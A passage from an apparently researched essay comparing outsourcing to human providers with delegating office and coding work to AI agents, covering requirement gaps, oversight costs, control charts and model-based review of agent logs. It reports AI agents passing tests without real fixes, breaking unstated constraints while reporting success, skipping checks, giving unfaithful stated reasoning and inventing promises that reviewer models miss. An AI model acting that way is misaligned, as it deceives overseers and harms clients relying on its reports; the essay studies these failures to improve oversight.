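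SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from November 2026, puts an agent in a position closer to that of an outside provider. The agent works in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each of whom may know part of what the task requires, and some of their requirements conflict (Faisal, 2026, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests*). The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that checked whether a change worked but completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments.

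Some of that gap may be arithmetic. If an assignment had five independent requirements and an agent met each one 63% of the time, it would meet all five about 10% of the time. The result still matters to a client that needs the whole job done, but it doesn't prove that the agents were especially bad at finding out what their colleagues wanted.

Data from ordinary companies also suggest that agents' drafts need a lot of correction. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) reports on a study of 718 firms by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard. After the firms adopted coding agents, they wrote about 30% more code but did not complete significantly more tasks in their tracking systems. Reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although the pull requests were no larger. Poorer drafts would explain the increase, but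 stricter approval rules may account for part of it.

Many rejected pull requests reflect ignorance of the project more than poor programming. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) lists reasons such as unwanted features and work that duplicated another pull request, along with some less related to requirements, such as reviewers never finishing the review. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), a study of 8,106 pull requests meant to fix problems, links rejection to failed tests, incomplete fixes and bad timing.

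Agent work can still need fixes after a maintainer approves it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 pull requests by agents after projects merged them. The odds that one later needed a fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects. In about 70% of cases, the same agent made the fix.

Some requirements are so obvious that people rarely state them. Someone who asks for a repair to a security flaw also expects the program to keep working as before. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws. Some of the repairs passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw, and some changed what the program did. A client could specify that the program's behaviour must be preserved, but it would have trouble specifying everything it expects. *AI-Generated Code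 Issues* (Bavota, 2026) identifies 87 types of problem in AI-written code, based on corrections, conversations with AI tools and interviews.

Work that needs correction can still save time. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) suggests that newer models speed up software developers, while early-2025 models slowed down experienced developers.

### Inferring requirements from a firm's records

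An agent may not need a complete specification if it can work out the missing requirements from the firm's records. After five years, the manufacturer would have about 600,000 old invoices with the clerks' decisions on them. An agent could search them all and notice that the clerks always approve one supplier's separate freight line. By contrast, the Indian engineers had only the old models that the senders chose to give them.

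Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this approach with a coding agent in *Learning to Commit*. They argue that current agents skip the period of study that separates an experienced contributor from "an outsourced newcomer". Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, attempted a task from a project's history without seeing the solution. It then compared its attempt with the change the project's experts had accepted, and recorded what it had missed as a rule for later tasks. After 24 such tasks, the researchers gave it new ones.

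In the most successful of four versions of the experiment, the files that the agent with the rules changed overlapped by 80% with those the experts changed, compared with 61% for an agent without the rules. The agent with the rules also wrote less unnecessary code, with changes 69% longer than the experts', compared with 159% longer for the other agent. The rules seem to have helped the agent find the right place for a change and reuse what the project already had.

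The rules helped less with unstated standards. Li and colleagues break down the judgments for only one version, in which the agent without the rules more often came closer to the project's coding style. In another version, the agent with the rules did worse overall. The experiment had only seven test tasks from one project, and language models judged the quality, so it can't show whether the rules would have led the maintainers to accept more of the work.

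Agents can miss requirements even when they have access to the records. The two projects in METR's first study were well documented and discussed their work in public, and METR believed that the tasks required no private information. The agent still left out documentation that the projects' standards required. That agent used an early-2025 model, but newer models have had similar trouble. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks with requirements that the user hadn't mentioned but the agent could discover. For example, an agent asked to delete old documents to free up space should first check which ones have backups. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. The paper included only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the failure rate on everyday requests is probably lower.

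Writing the local rules down for the agent doesn't always help either. Many software projects now include a file of instructions for agents, often called AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed these instructions and tested their work more thoroughly, but their results did not improve significantly. SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks used, scores code by whether it passes the tests, so a file that made code more acceptable to maintainers might not have changed the score.

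Records also tend to show what people did without explaining why. The Indian engineers had this problem with old models, and the TCS engineer had it with the bank's source code. Software projects are better off than most, because programmers often attach an explanation to a change, while an approved invoice usually comes with none. The system in *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) lets an agent look up past code changes along with their explanations and the problems that prompted them.

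An agent that sees decisions without the reasons for them can easily learn the wrong rule. Suppose the manufacturer's clerks were always short of time and approved every invoice under €200 without checking it. An agent that studied their decisions might conclude that small invoices don't need checking, since the records would fit that rule perfectly. A forger who discovered this could send hundreds of fake ones.

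A person who knows the work can often spot such a mistake quickly. The system in *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) collects changes to the rules that coding agents keep for individual projects, and asks for approval before adding them to a shared collection. Similarly, the manufacturer could have its agent list the rules it had inferred from old invoices, with a few examples of each, and ask an experienced clerk to accept or reject them. The clerk would find this easier than writing the rules from memory, and would probably recognise the rule about small invoices as a bad habit. But the list would not include rules for situations that had never come up.

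## Handing over knowledge and what it costs

Documents leave so much out that outsourcing clients also pass on knowledge in person. This takes a lot of their staff's time, none of which appears on the provider's bill.

### The transition phase

Suppose the manufacturer has chosen a provider abroad to check its invoices. Four of the provider's clerks might first spend six weeks at the manufacturer's office. They begin by shadowing the experienced clerks, sitting beside them and watching them work. Then the visitors do the work while the experienced clerks watch and correct them. The two groups write the procedures together, since newcomers ask about steps that the others no longer think about. In a trial run, both teams check the same invoices separately and discuss every decision they disagree on. Three of the visitors then go home to teach their colleagues, and the fourth stays as a coordinator,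 passing questions and answers between the two offices.

*The Firm as a Coordination System* (Srikanth and Puranam, 2014) reports that 20% to 30% of the provider's staff in offshore software projects typically work in the client's country. Offshoring saves money by moving work to places with lower wages, so each person who works in the client's country reduces the saving. Even so, projects with no provider staff there are very rare.

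A client can teach the provider enough about its business for the provider to work out the details itself, or it can write a specification so detailed that the provider hardly needs to understand the business. Most clients do some of each, and both take time.

### Six projects at a German financial firm

Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, studied what this time amounts to. They compared six projects that one large German financial company had given to Indian providers, and held 27 interviews with people on both sides. They define client extra costs as everything the client spends on a project beyond its payments to the provider, and they found four kinds after the contract was signed:

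- **Specification and design:** stating what the software must do and sometimes how to build it.
- **Knowledge transfer:** teaching the provider's staff what they need to know about the client.
- **Control:** making sure that the provider's work meets the client's objectives.
- **Coordination:** fitting together the people and tasks on the two sides.

The costs were generally higher when the work required more knowledge of the client's own processes and systems.

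| Project | Knowledge of the client required | Client extra costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the current account system | High | High |
| Building a billing system for corporate payments | High | High |
| Maintaining an old payment platform | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Maintaining a subsidiary's payment software | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Maintaining systems for corporate customers' access | Medium | Low |
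| Building a financial information portal | Low to medium | Low to medium |

The current account system was more than 25 years old and contained business rules that even the department using it had forgotten. The provider had planned to work out the rules by analysing the program with its own tools, but it still needed the client's help. The business case assumed that the provider would do 60% of the work, but according to one of the client's managers, it did 30%. On the billing project, the manager needed three more people to coordinate the work, at a cost of about €600,000.

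The project on corporate customers' access cost less than its need for knowledge would suggest. The provider's project leader and another team member had already worked on related systems at the same company. The provider that rebuilt the account system had also worked there before, but on very different projects, and that experience didn't help as much.

The company hadn't tracked its employees' hours, so Dibbern and colleagues rated the costs as low, medium or high from what people told them. The company's project managers later agreed with the ratings. The sample deliberately included projects with high and low costs, so it can't show how common high costs are. The study does show that a company can run a project to save money without knowing whether it does. One project manager said nobody had looked at the original business case again.

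### Willing providers who lacked knowledge

Transaction cost economics explains control costs by the risk of dishonesty. The client pays to monitor the provider because the provider may cut corners when it can get away with it. Dibbern and colleagues contrast this with another explanation, that an honest provider may still do poor work because it doesn't know enough about the client.

The interviews mostly supported the second explanation. The client's staff described the provider's programmers as motivated and willing to learn. The software often fell short because the programmers had misunderstood the requirements or the underlying business, and the client then spent more time looking for errors. A penalty for poor work wouldn't have helped them see which rule they had missed.

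Staffing was the main exception. Many of the provider's people came straight from university, and experienced ones moved to other projects or left the company. Dibbern and colleagues consider this possible opportunism, since the provider should have warned the client before signing. After each departure, the client had to explain the same things again. On the billing project, one key person learned a great deal and then left for good.

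Several German interviewees complained that the Indian staff rarely asked questions or said when they hadn't understood something. The researchers put this down partly to culture, although they acknowledge that being German themselves may have influenced their judgment. Inexperience could also explain some of it, since people new to a business often don't know what to ask. The manager of the account project had the provider's staff explain back what they had just learned, which helps whether the cause is culture or inexperience. On another project, the client began asking for partial results after the provider had spent a long time on a document that went in the wrong direction.

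### Calculating the saving

The saving from outsourcing is what remains of the in-house cost after the client has paid the provider and covered its own extra costs:

Saving = in-house cost − payment to the provider − (specification and design + knowledge transfer + control + coordination)

The figures below are invented. The manufacturer has 120,000 invoices a year, and a clerk takes five minutes to check each one. At €30 an hour, checking them in-house costs €300,000 a year.

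| First year, invented figures | Human provider | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| In-house cost | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Payment to the provider | €120,000 | €6,000 |
| Specification and design | €25,000 | €50,000 |
| Knowledge transfer | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Control | €35,000 | €90,000 |
| Coordination | €30,000 | €10,000 |
| **Saving** | **€60,000** | **€114,000** |

The agent costs more to control in this example because someone at the manufacturer spends a minute and a half reviewing each of its decisions. The manufacturer's own time makes up 97% of its spending when it uses the agent, compared with half when it uses the human provider.

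A cheaper agent would therefore make little difference. Even a free one would raise the saving by only €6,000, or 5%. But if checking a decision took three minutes instead of one and a half, the saving would fall from €114,000 to €24,000. The manufacturer breaks even at 3.4 minutes of checking per invoice, and a free agent would raise that to only 3.5 minutes.

The formula leaves out the cost of choosing a provider and negotiating the contract, which Dibbern and colleagues didn't study. It also leaves out wrong payments that nobody catches. A manufacturer that stopped checking the agent's decisions would appear to save €90,000 until a forged invoice got through.

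### Common ground

Clients can reduce these costs by organising the work better. *Integrating distributed work* (Srikanth and Puranam, 2011) used survey data on 126 offshored business processes and found that they tended to perform worse when they depended heavily on work that stayed in the home country. Checking invoices, for example, depends on warehouse records. If the warehouse starts recording partial deliveries differently, the provider may reject valid invoices until someone tells it about the change.

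Three approaches reduced the harm. One is for the two sides to keep communicating, so that the provider hears about the warehouse's change when it happens. Another is modular design, which means dividing the work so that each part depends little on the others and specifying exactly what passes between them. For example, the manufacturer might send a file of invoices and delivery records each night in a fixed format and get back a list of decisions.

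The third approach is to build common ground, which is knowledge that two parties share and know that they share. Suppose the manufacturer and the provider both know that one supplier bills freight on a separate line, but the manufacturer isn't sure that the provider knows. It will send a reminder or recheck that supplier's invoices, even though the provider would have got them right. People often build common ground without discussing the task, by having worked together before or by watching each other work. Srikanth and Puranam found that common ground had an effect distinct from those of communication and modular design, and suggest that firms may invest too little in it. Their evidence is a survey, so better-run processes may simply have had more of all three.

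Common ground may also explain why providers keep so many people near the client. In their later study, based on interviews about 60 software projects, Srikanth and Puranam found that teams in different places relied heavily on this unspoken coordination if they belonged to the same firm. It was harder between firms, which lacked a shared history and a common boss. A provider's coordinator in the client's office can learn how the client works and explain it to colleagues at the provider.

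Modular design also has limits. Mani, Srikanth and Bharadwaj (2014), in *Efficacy of R&D work in offshore captive centers*, surveyed 132 foreign-owned research centres in India. Dividing the work into separate modules was largely ineffective when the tasks varied a lot, had no clear procedure or were new to the centre. Sharing information continuously helped with unfamiliar tasks. The centres belonged to the companies they worked for, so conflicts of interest between client and provider are less likely to explain these results. Comparing an invoice with an order would suit a modular arrangement, but finding out why they differ would often require a conversation.

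### Briefing an agent

The operator can give an agent some of what the visiting clerks would have learned in six weeks at the manufacturer's office by providing an instruction file, access to the company's records, old invoices as examples and a memory file for corrections.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a framework for describing how developers supervise coding agents, treats maintaining instructions, memory files, checklists and templates as a separate task, alongside monitoring the agent, reviewing its work and fixing mistakes by hand. In the formula, this maintenance belongs to specification and knowledge transfer.

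Giving an agent a file doesn't create full common ground. The manufacturer knows the freight rule is in the file, but not whether the agent will apply it to a particular invoice. The manufacturer could use the German manager's remedy and ask the agent to explain the rule back. That would reveal some misunderstandings, but an agent can state a rule correctly and still fail to follow it, so a trial run on old invoices gives better evidence.

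### Whether agents notice what is missing

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask about gaps in their instructions, as a good clerk would. The researchers removed or blurred one kind of information at a time in 48 computer tasks: the goal, the context needed to reach it, or the constraints on what the agent was allowed to do. They ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, for 20,160 runs in total. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate what answers would have achieved, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task.

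| Information missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | not applicable |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Missing constraints are the most worrying case because the agents finished as many tasks as before. The zero looks harsher than it is because the scoring held agents to rules that nobody had told them, though an outsourcing client would do the same. If the manufacturer forgot to say that nobody may change a supplier's bank details, an agent could change them, pay the invoice and report success. Unlike a missing goal, a missing constraint gives the agent no obvious reason to ask, so it can carry on as if nothing were missing, which is why the estimated benefit of answering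 questions is so small in the last row.

The harness made a large difference to how often agents asked questions. When information was incomplete, agents asked a question in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the four harnesses, and in 26.6% of runs in the fourth, NullClaw. The models were the same, so an operator may be able to get agents to ask more often by changing the harness, without waiting for a better model.

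Vague instructions can be harder to notice than missing ones. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail could make the gap visible. The estimates in AM-Bench suggest the same about goals. Agents did worse without a goal than with an ambiguous one, but would have done better if someone had answered their questions.

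Research agents, which search the web and write reports, have similar trouble. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave three agents research questions with details removed, such as the period or population of interest. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing the omissions. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead without asking. The reports met the user's needs less well, but their citations remained as accurate as before, so a client that checked only the sources would have missed the decline.

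The people asking may not know what they left out either. Wen and colleagues collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers rephrased a question after seeing an agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information missing from the first. An early draft can therefore bring out requirements that the client couldn't have listed in advance, much as the partial results did at the German company.

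### The value and cost of a question

Pu and colleagues removed important details from tasks in three existing benchmarks and let agents put questions to a simulated user, played by a language model that had seen the full instructions. The figures below are for tasks involving many different software tools, and a task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

| Model | Runs with a question | Success without a user to ask | Success with a user to ask |
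|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

GPT-5.2 asked the most questions but gained the least from each. All three models had succeeded on at least 93% of the original tasks, so asking recovered much but not all of the loss. How often a model asked also depended on the type of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs on these tasks but in only 11% of runs on programming tasks. These models are about a year old. The simulated user was also always available and knew the answer, but the manufacturer's purchasing department may be unavailable or not know it.

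Operators can influence how often agents ask questions. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when its instructions described a user who was sitting there waiting to help. It asked 124 when they described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, and the executive still got about two thirds of the improvement.

Instructions may not be enough to make an agent ask good questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models they had only prompted to clarify either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They propose training models in when and how to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, partly because the answers give the agent irrelevant material.

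The manufacturer's cost for answering questions depends mainly on how many the agent asks. If the agent asked about 2% of its 10,000 monthly invoices and each answer took three minutes, the answers would cost €300 a month. At 27%, close to the highest rate in AM-Bench, they would cost €4,050. Many of the questions would probably be about the same few suppliers, so storing each answer where the agent will find it could save most of that money.

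*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that on the most complex tasks, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When users did interrupt, the most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Claude classified the reasons, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models, more experienced users, or both could explain the change.

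### Time spent on briefing and review

Few studies have measured the time people spend on each part of supervising an agent, and most of those concern programmers. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) used labelled screen recordings of work on 74 programming tasks. Developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), people working with a coding agent spent more than 12 minutes of effort on average. Understanding what the agent had done probably took more of this effort than typing the next instruction.

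Those tools are now old, but supervising agents still takes effort. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Most said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. Developers stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for.

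People may also underestimate this time, as the German company did. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) found that engineers reported spending only slightly more time reviewing code than before, and less time testing. The researchers had expected more, and suggest that engineers may not count reading an AI's output and deciding what to keep as testing or review. A manufacturer that wants to know whether its agent saves money should therefore record the time its staff spend on it, including unplanned time.

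### What people and agents retain

A provider's clerks learn as they work. After a year, they know which suppliers make mistakes and whom to call about a missing delivery record, and they need less help. One member of the German account team always dealt with the same people and saw their work improve. But when clerks leave, they take much of this knowledge with them. The provider's manager on that project put its annual staff turnover at 7% to 8%, compared with an Indian average of about 30%. At the Indian average, the manufacturer in the invented example might have to repeat nearly a third of its €30,000 of teaching every year.

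An agent doesn't resign, but it keeps only the lessons that someone stores in its file or trains into the model. Once a lesson is in the file, the operator can give it to a thousand copies of the agent at no extra cost, while an outsourcing provider has to teach each new clerk.

Because the agent's briefing is stored, after the first year the manufacturer pays only to keep it up to date. It still pays €90,000 every year to review the agent's decisions, because a stored briefing doesn't show that the agent followed it. To spend less on review without accepting more risk, the manufacturer needs a cheaper way to find the invoices that went wrong.

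## Monitoring work in progress

Management researchers call it outcome control when a client judges results, for instance by rechecking finished invoices, and behaviour control when the client judges how people did the work.

### Which work suits which kind of control

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, argues that the choice depends on whether an organisation can measure the results and whether it knows which steps lead to good ones. For each combination, the table gives Ouchi's example and adds an office task.

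| | The client knows how the work should be done | The client doesn't fully know |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are measurable** | Either kind of control (Apollo moon programme; comparing an invoice with an order) | Outcome control (fashion boutique; persuading late customers to pay) |
| **Results are hard to measure** | Behaviour control (tin can plant; checking that a new supplier is genuine) | Neither (research laboratory; advising on which market to enter) |

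A boutique can judge a buyer by counting how many of the buyer's dresses it had to mark down, even though nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell. In a tin can plant, a manager who sees every worker and machine perform the right steps knows the cans are good without looking at them. But cans are easy to inspect, so supplier checks are a better example of why to monitor the steps. Most new suppliers are genuine, so a clerk who accepts them all unchecked will look accurate for years.

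When both conditions hold, the choice between monitoring the work and judging its results depends on how much damage a failure would do. NASA could have judged the moon programme by whether its landings succeeded, but one failure would have been too damaging, so hundreds of ground controllers watched every step. The same reasoning applies to payments. The manufacturer might eventually discover that it had paid a forged invoice, but by then the money would probably be gone.

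When neither condition holds, Ouchi finds that organisations fall back on choosing people carefully and teaching them the right values. A research laboratory can't prescribe the steps to a discovery, and it may take decades to recognise a good one. It therefore hires scientists whose long training has taught them what counts as good work, and rewards such work through rituals such as seminars and conferences. A client that gives this kind of work to an AI agent has less to rely on, because it can choose a model that did well on other tasks but can't easily confirm that the model does this one well.

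Watching people work is expensive. In a company's parts division that Ouchi studied, 22 employees were able to buy about 100,000 different items a year because they could compare manufacturers' prices without examining how each manufacturer worked. The warehouse, where foremen watched people pick and pack, had about 1,400 employees, including 150 managers. Close monitoring can also offend people, who then do only what the rules demand and need even closer supervision, though an agent presumably wouldn't react this way.

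### How BPO clients monitor their providers

The simplest method is to check a random share of the work at a rate fixed in the contract. Aron and Singh describe an offshore provider that agreed to check 12% of an American bank's transactions. Once the bank's representatives stopped watching, the provider checked only 5%, and the bank bore the cost of the extra errors. If the manufacturer's 10,000 monthly invoices included 30 wrong approvals, checking 12% at random would find about four of them, and checking 5% would find one or two.

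In an essay for the business school Wharton, Aron describes secondary monitoring, which means checking the people who monitor the work, and reports that one large financial firm gave this job its own title, "process champion". Aron recommends it mainly for errors that are hard to trace. Paying an invoice twice costs money immediately, and the client can usually identify the mistake. But if an analyst wrongly reports that a group of customers is unprofitable, the damage comes later, when a manager acts on the report, and by then it may be impossible to tell who made the error. Most such errors seemed to start in one to three tasks within a process, so a client can concentrate its monitoring there.

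Some clients watch the work live. The Indian provider Office Tiger prepared research for investment banks, and nearly a third of its deadlines fell within an hour, so monthly reports would have come too late to be useful. The company's T-Track system showed the productivity and quality of each team and, if necessary, each worker. The banks could use it to reassign staff or change the quality checks and priorities.

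Clients also need a way for workers to pass on cases they can't handle. Ford had its own managers supervise a provider's staff at Ford's premises in Chennai, where the managers could help with decisions as calls came in. A company that Aron and Singh call Alpha Corp. outsourced calls to customers who seemed likely to leave, but the provider's staff often had to put customers on hold to ask Alpha's supervisors what they could offer. The questions took up more and more of the managers' time, and the provider kept fewer customers than it had hoped.

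### Evidence from offshore processes

*Monitoring process quality in off-shore outsourcing* (Aron, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2008) combined a model of monitoring with a survey in several countries. Jayanty, one of those colleagues, had already described similar research in a dissertation. *Studies in process quality, risk and governance in offshore outsourcing of services* (Jayanty, 2006) modelled the dealings between client and provider as a game and estimated the model from a survey that ran for several years. Jayanty concludes that real-time monitoring greatly reduces the risk that a provider will cut corners undetected, and so lets clients outsource more complex work. That conclusion rests partly on a model in which the provider's incentives are the main problem. At the German financial firm, the providers were mostly willing but didn't know enough about the client, so monitoring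 could have helped them only if someone also explained what they had misunderstood.

More detailed data come from *Determinants Of Output Quality In Offshore Outsourcing Of Services*, a field study that measured 196 processes at 13 firms every quarter for 18 months. It defined quality as one minus the error rate. In the preliminary results, quality was higher when the client monitored work in progress through a shared information system, and also when it had its own manager on site. The results show the direction of these effects but not their size. The analysis controlled for differences between industries, countries, clients and providers, but the firms had chosen which processes to monitor, so something else about those processes may explain the higher quality. An on-site manager may also improve the work as much by answering questions as by catching people who cut corners.

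The study's interviews help explain when clients need such monitoring. Managers said that calculations were fairly easy to inspect afterwards, but work involving persuasion or interpretation took a lot of effort to inspect. A client checking whether a report on a possible merger met its own standards had to do almost as much work as the provider had done to write it.

Aron and Singh compared three arrangements for financial processes over two years: a client's own offshore centre, an ordinary provider, and a provider that worked closely with the client under its supervision. The client's own centre had the best quality throughout. The supervised provider improved most, nearly matched the centre's quality and cost less. Aron and Singh give no figures, and the comparison supports the arrangement they recommend.

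The value of exchanging information also seems to depend on how the client pays. In a survey of 134 BPO relationships, *An Empirical Analysis of the Contractual and Information Structures* found that exchanging information mattered more under time-and-materials contracts than under fixed-price ones. This may be because a provider with a fixed price bears the cost of its own inefficiency. Paying for an agent by usage is more like a time-and-materials contract, since the client pays for every unnecessary step.

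### Control charts

A dashboard that displays this month's error rate doesn't tell the client whether a rise means anything. Samples vary by chance, and a manager who reacts to every bad month will spend a lot of time looking for causes that don't exist. A control chart addresses this by plotting the error rate over time between two limits that mark the range to expect from chance. For a proportion of errors, the usual limits are:

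p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the process's normal error rate and n is the number of items in each sample. The square root is the standard deviation of the sample's error rate, so the limits lie three standard deviations from the normal rate. If the lower limit is negative, the chart uses zero, as in SAS's statistical software guide *PCHART Statement*.

Suppose the manufacturer rechecks 200 invoices a month and counts every mistake, including minor ones such as a wrong cost code. The clerks normally make mistakes on 4% of invoices, or eight in the sample. The square root of 0.04 × 0.96/200 is about 0.0139, and three times that is about 4.2 percentage points. The upper limit is therefore 8.2%, and the lower limit is zero. The manufacturer should open a special investigation after a month with 17 mistakes, but not after one with 12. With 800 invoices in the sample, the limits would narrow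 to 1.9% and 6.1%.

Work can stay within the control limits and still be bad. ELFT's *P Chart Formulas* (2017), a worksheet from an NHS trust in London, works through an example with 1,268 defects among 1,893 items over 20 days. The centre line is at 67%, and the upper limit varies between 80% and 83% because the number of items differs from day to day. A process could stay within those limits indefinitely while two thirds of its output was defective. The chart helps a client notice a change, but the client still needs to define an acceptable defect rate in the specification and the SLA.

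The method also works poorly for rare errors. If three approvals per thousand are wrong, the upper limit for a sample of 200 is just under 1.5%, so three wrong approvals in one month would cross it. Chance alone would produce that about once every three and a half years, much more often than the formula is meant to allow. If the true error rate doubled, the manufacturer would wait eight months on average for the chart to show it.

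A model update can make a chart useless without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent has the same 4% error rate as the clerks, and the operator switches to a new model that makes mistakes on only 2% of invoices. A few months later, a large supplier changes its invoice layout, and the rate rises to 5%, or ten mistakes in 200 invoices. Errors have more than doubled, but the rate is still below the old chart's limit of 8.2%. If the operator had reset the baseline to 2% after the switch, the limit would be just under 5%, and ten mistakes would exceed it.

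The operator therefore needs a new baseline after each update. If it waited for 20 monthly samples, the number of points in the NHS example, it would probably change the model again before the chart was ready. It can instead set provisional limits by running the new version on past invoices with known answers, then recheck more live invoices than usual for the first few weeks.

### When workers aim at the measure

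Measuring work can change how it is done, particularly if payment depends on the measurements. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In the main version of the model, the worker cares how much total effort the job takes, but not which task it goes to. A bonus for speed alone would therefore draw a clerk's effort away from careful checking, and a larger bonus would draw away more.

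Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure part of the work well. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for tasks that compete with it. For example, critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing. An employer can also assign the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. The manufacturer could set a speed target for the clerks who compare invoices with orders, and none for those who investigate mismatches. Separation helps less within a single comparison, because the same clerk must be both fast and careful.

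The model also covers workers who influence the measure without doing any of the work it is meant to track. This happened in Lincolnshire, where the security company G4S took over the police force's support services in 2012 under a ten-year, £200 million contract. The company had to answer 92% of emergency calls within ten seconds or pay a fine. After the first year, it presented the measure as a sign of success, with 93% of calls answered in time compared with 89% before, according to BBC News' *G4S claims improved Lincolnshire 999 call answer times*.

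*Control room staff sacked after claims they made test calls* (Hudson, 2016) reports allegations that, in late 2015, control room staff rang the emergency number during quiet periods and answered promptly. Equipment test calls had typically numbered 30 to 40 a month that year, but rose to 139 in October, 236 in November and 349 in December. Allegations from inside the organisation, not the performance figures, prompted an inquiry. It ended with two people dismissed and one cleared, and two others had resigned.

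ITV News' *999 call handlers suspended after 'making hundreds of bogus calls'* (2016) reports that 89.24% of genuine calls in December were answered in time, and that the bogus calls, which didn't help anyone in an emergency, would have raised the figure to around 93%. That doesn't fit Hudson's count of 8,153 calls in the month. If the target applied to all of them, 349 quick answers would have raised the rate by only about half a percentage point. The press reports may have mixed different kinds of call.

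An operator can distort an AI agent's work, much as a bonus can distort a person's, by choosing between versions of the agent. If the operator tries ten sets of instructions and keeps the version that processes invoices fastest and sends the fewest to a person, that version may well skip checks, even though the operator never told it to hurry.

### What an agent's log contains

An operator can record every tool call an agent makes, with the data it sent and received. Clients of human providers had to rely on samples, dashboards and visits. The manufacturer could use a simple program to search all 10,000 logs each month for approvals made without opening the delivery record. Behaviour control would then take little effort, and the control chart would have a much larger sample. If the agent normally skipped the record on 2% of invoices, the limits for 10,000 would be about 1.6% and 2.4%. With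 limits that narrow, harmless changes, such as an unusual mix of suppliers, will also trigger alarms.

The log records what the agent did but not why. If an agent opened the order, opened the delivery record and approved the invoice, the manufacturer knows that it retrieved the delivered quantity but not whether the quantity affected its decision. Many agents also write down their reasoning, but *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) notes that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. A clerk's account of a decision can be unreliable too, but an operator can test an agent in a way it can't test a clerk. It can change the quantity in a copy of the delivery record, run the agent again and see whether it still approves the invoice.

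### Models that review agents

Many operators have another language model review the agent's work because nobody has time to read 10,000 logs a month. Mohammadi tested such reviewers on a simulated customer support desk with a written procedure for refunds. An agent had to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and confirm that the customer was eligible before paying. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program made 300 faulty ones by inserting one fault into each copy of a correct run, such as a refund without the eligibility check. Because the faults were inserted deliberately, the reviewers' mistakes could not be confused with disagreements between human judges.

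| Reviewer | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 67% | 0% |
| Medium-sized model, given only the request and the final reply | 61% | 33% |
| The same model, given the whole record and told to check each step | 86% | 0% |
| Majority vote of three step-by-step reviews | 84% | 1% |
| Smaller model, told to check each step | 99% | 100% |

Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. The reviewer that read only the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often because the text was identical. Its flags therefore did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones, and a better model could not have done so from the reply alone. A client that reads only an agent's final message faces the same limit with ungrounded answers.

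When Mohammadi gave the same model the whole record and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults. The instruction mattered too, since a reviewer that saw every step but was told to judge only the reply did clearly worse. However, the step-by-step reviewer seldom checked whether the reply was true. In one kind of fault, the agent invented a promise to the customer. The reviewer always noticed one of the four promises used, but it caught the other three in only one of 42 runs.

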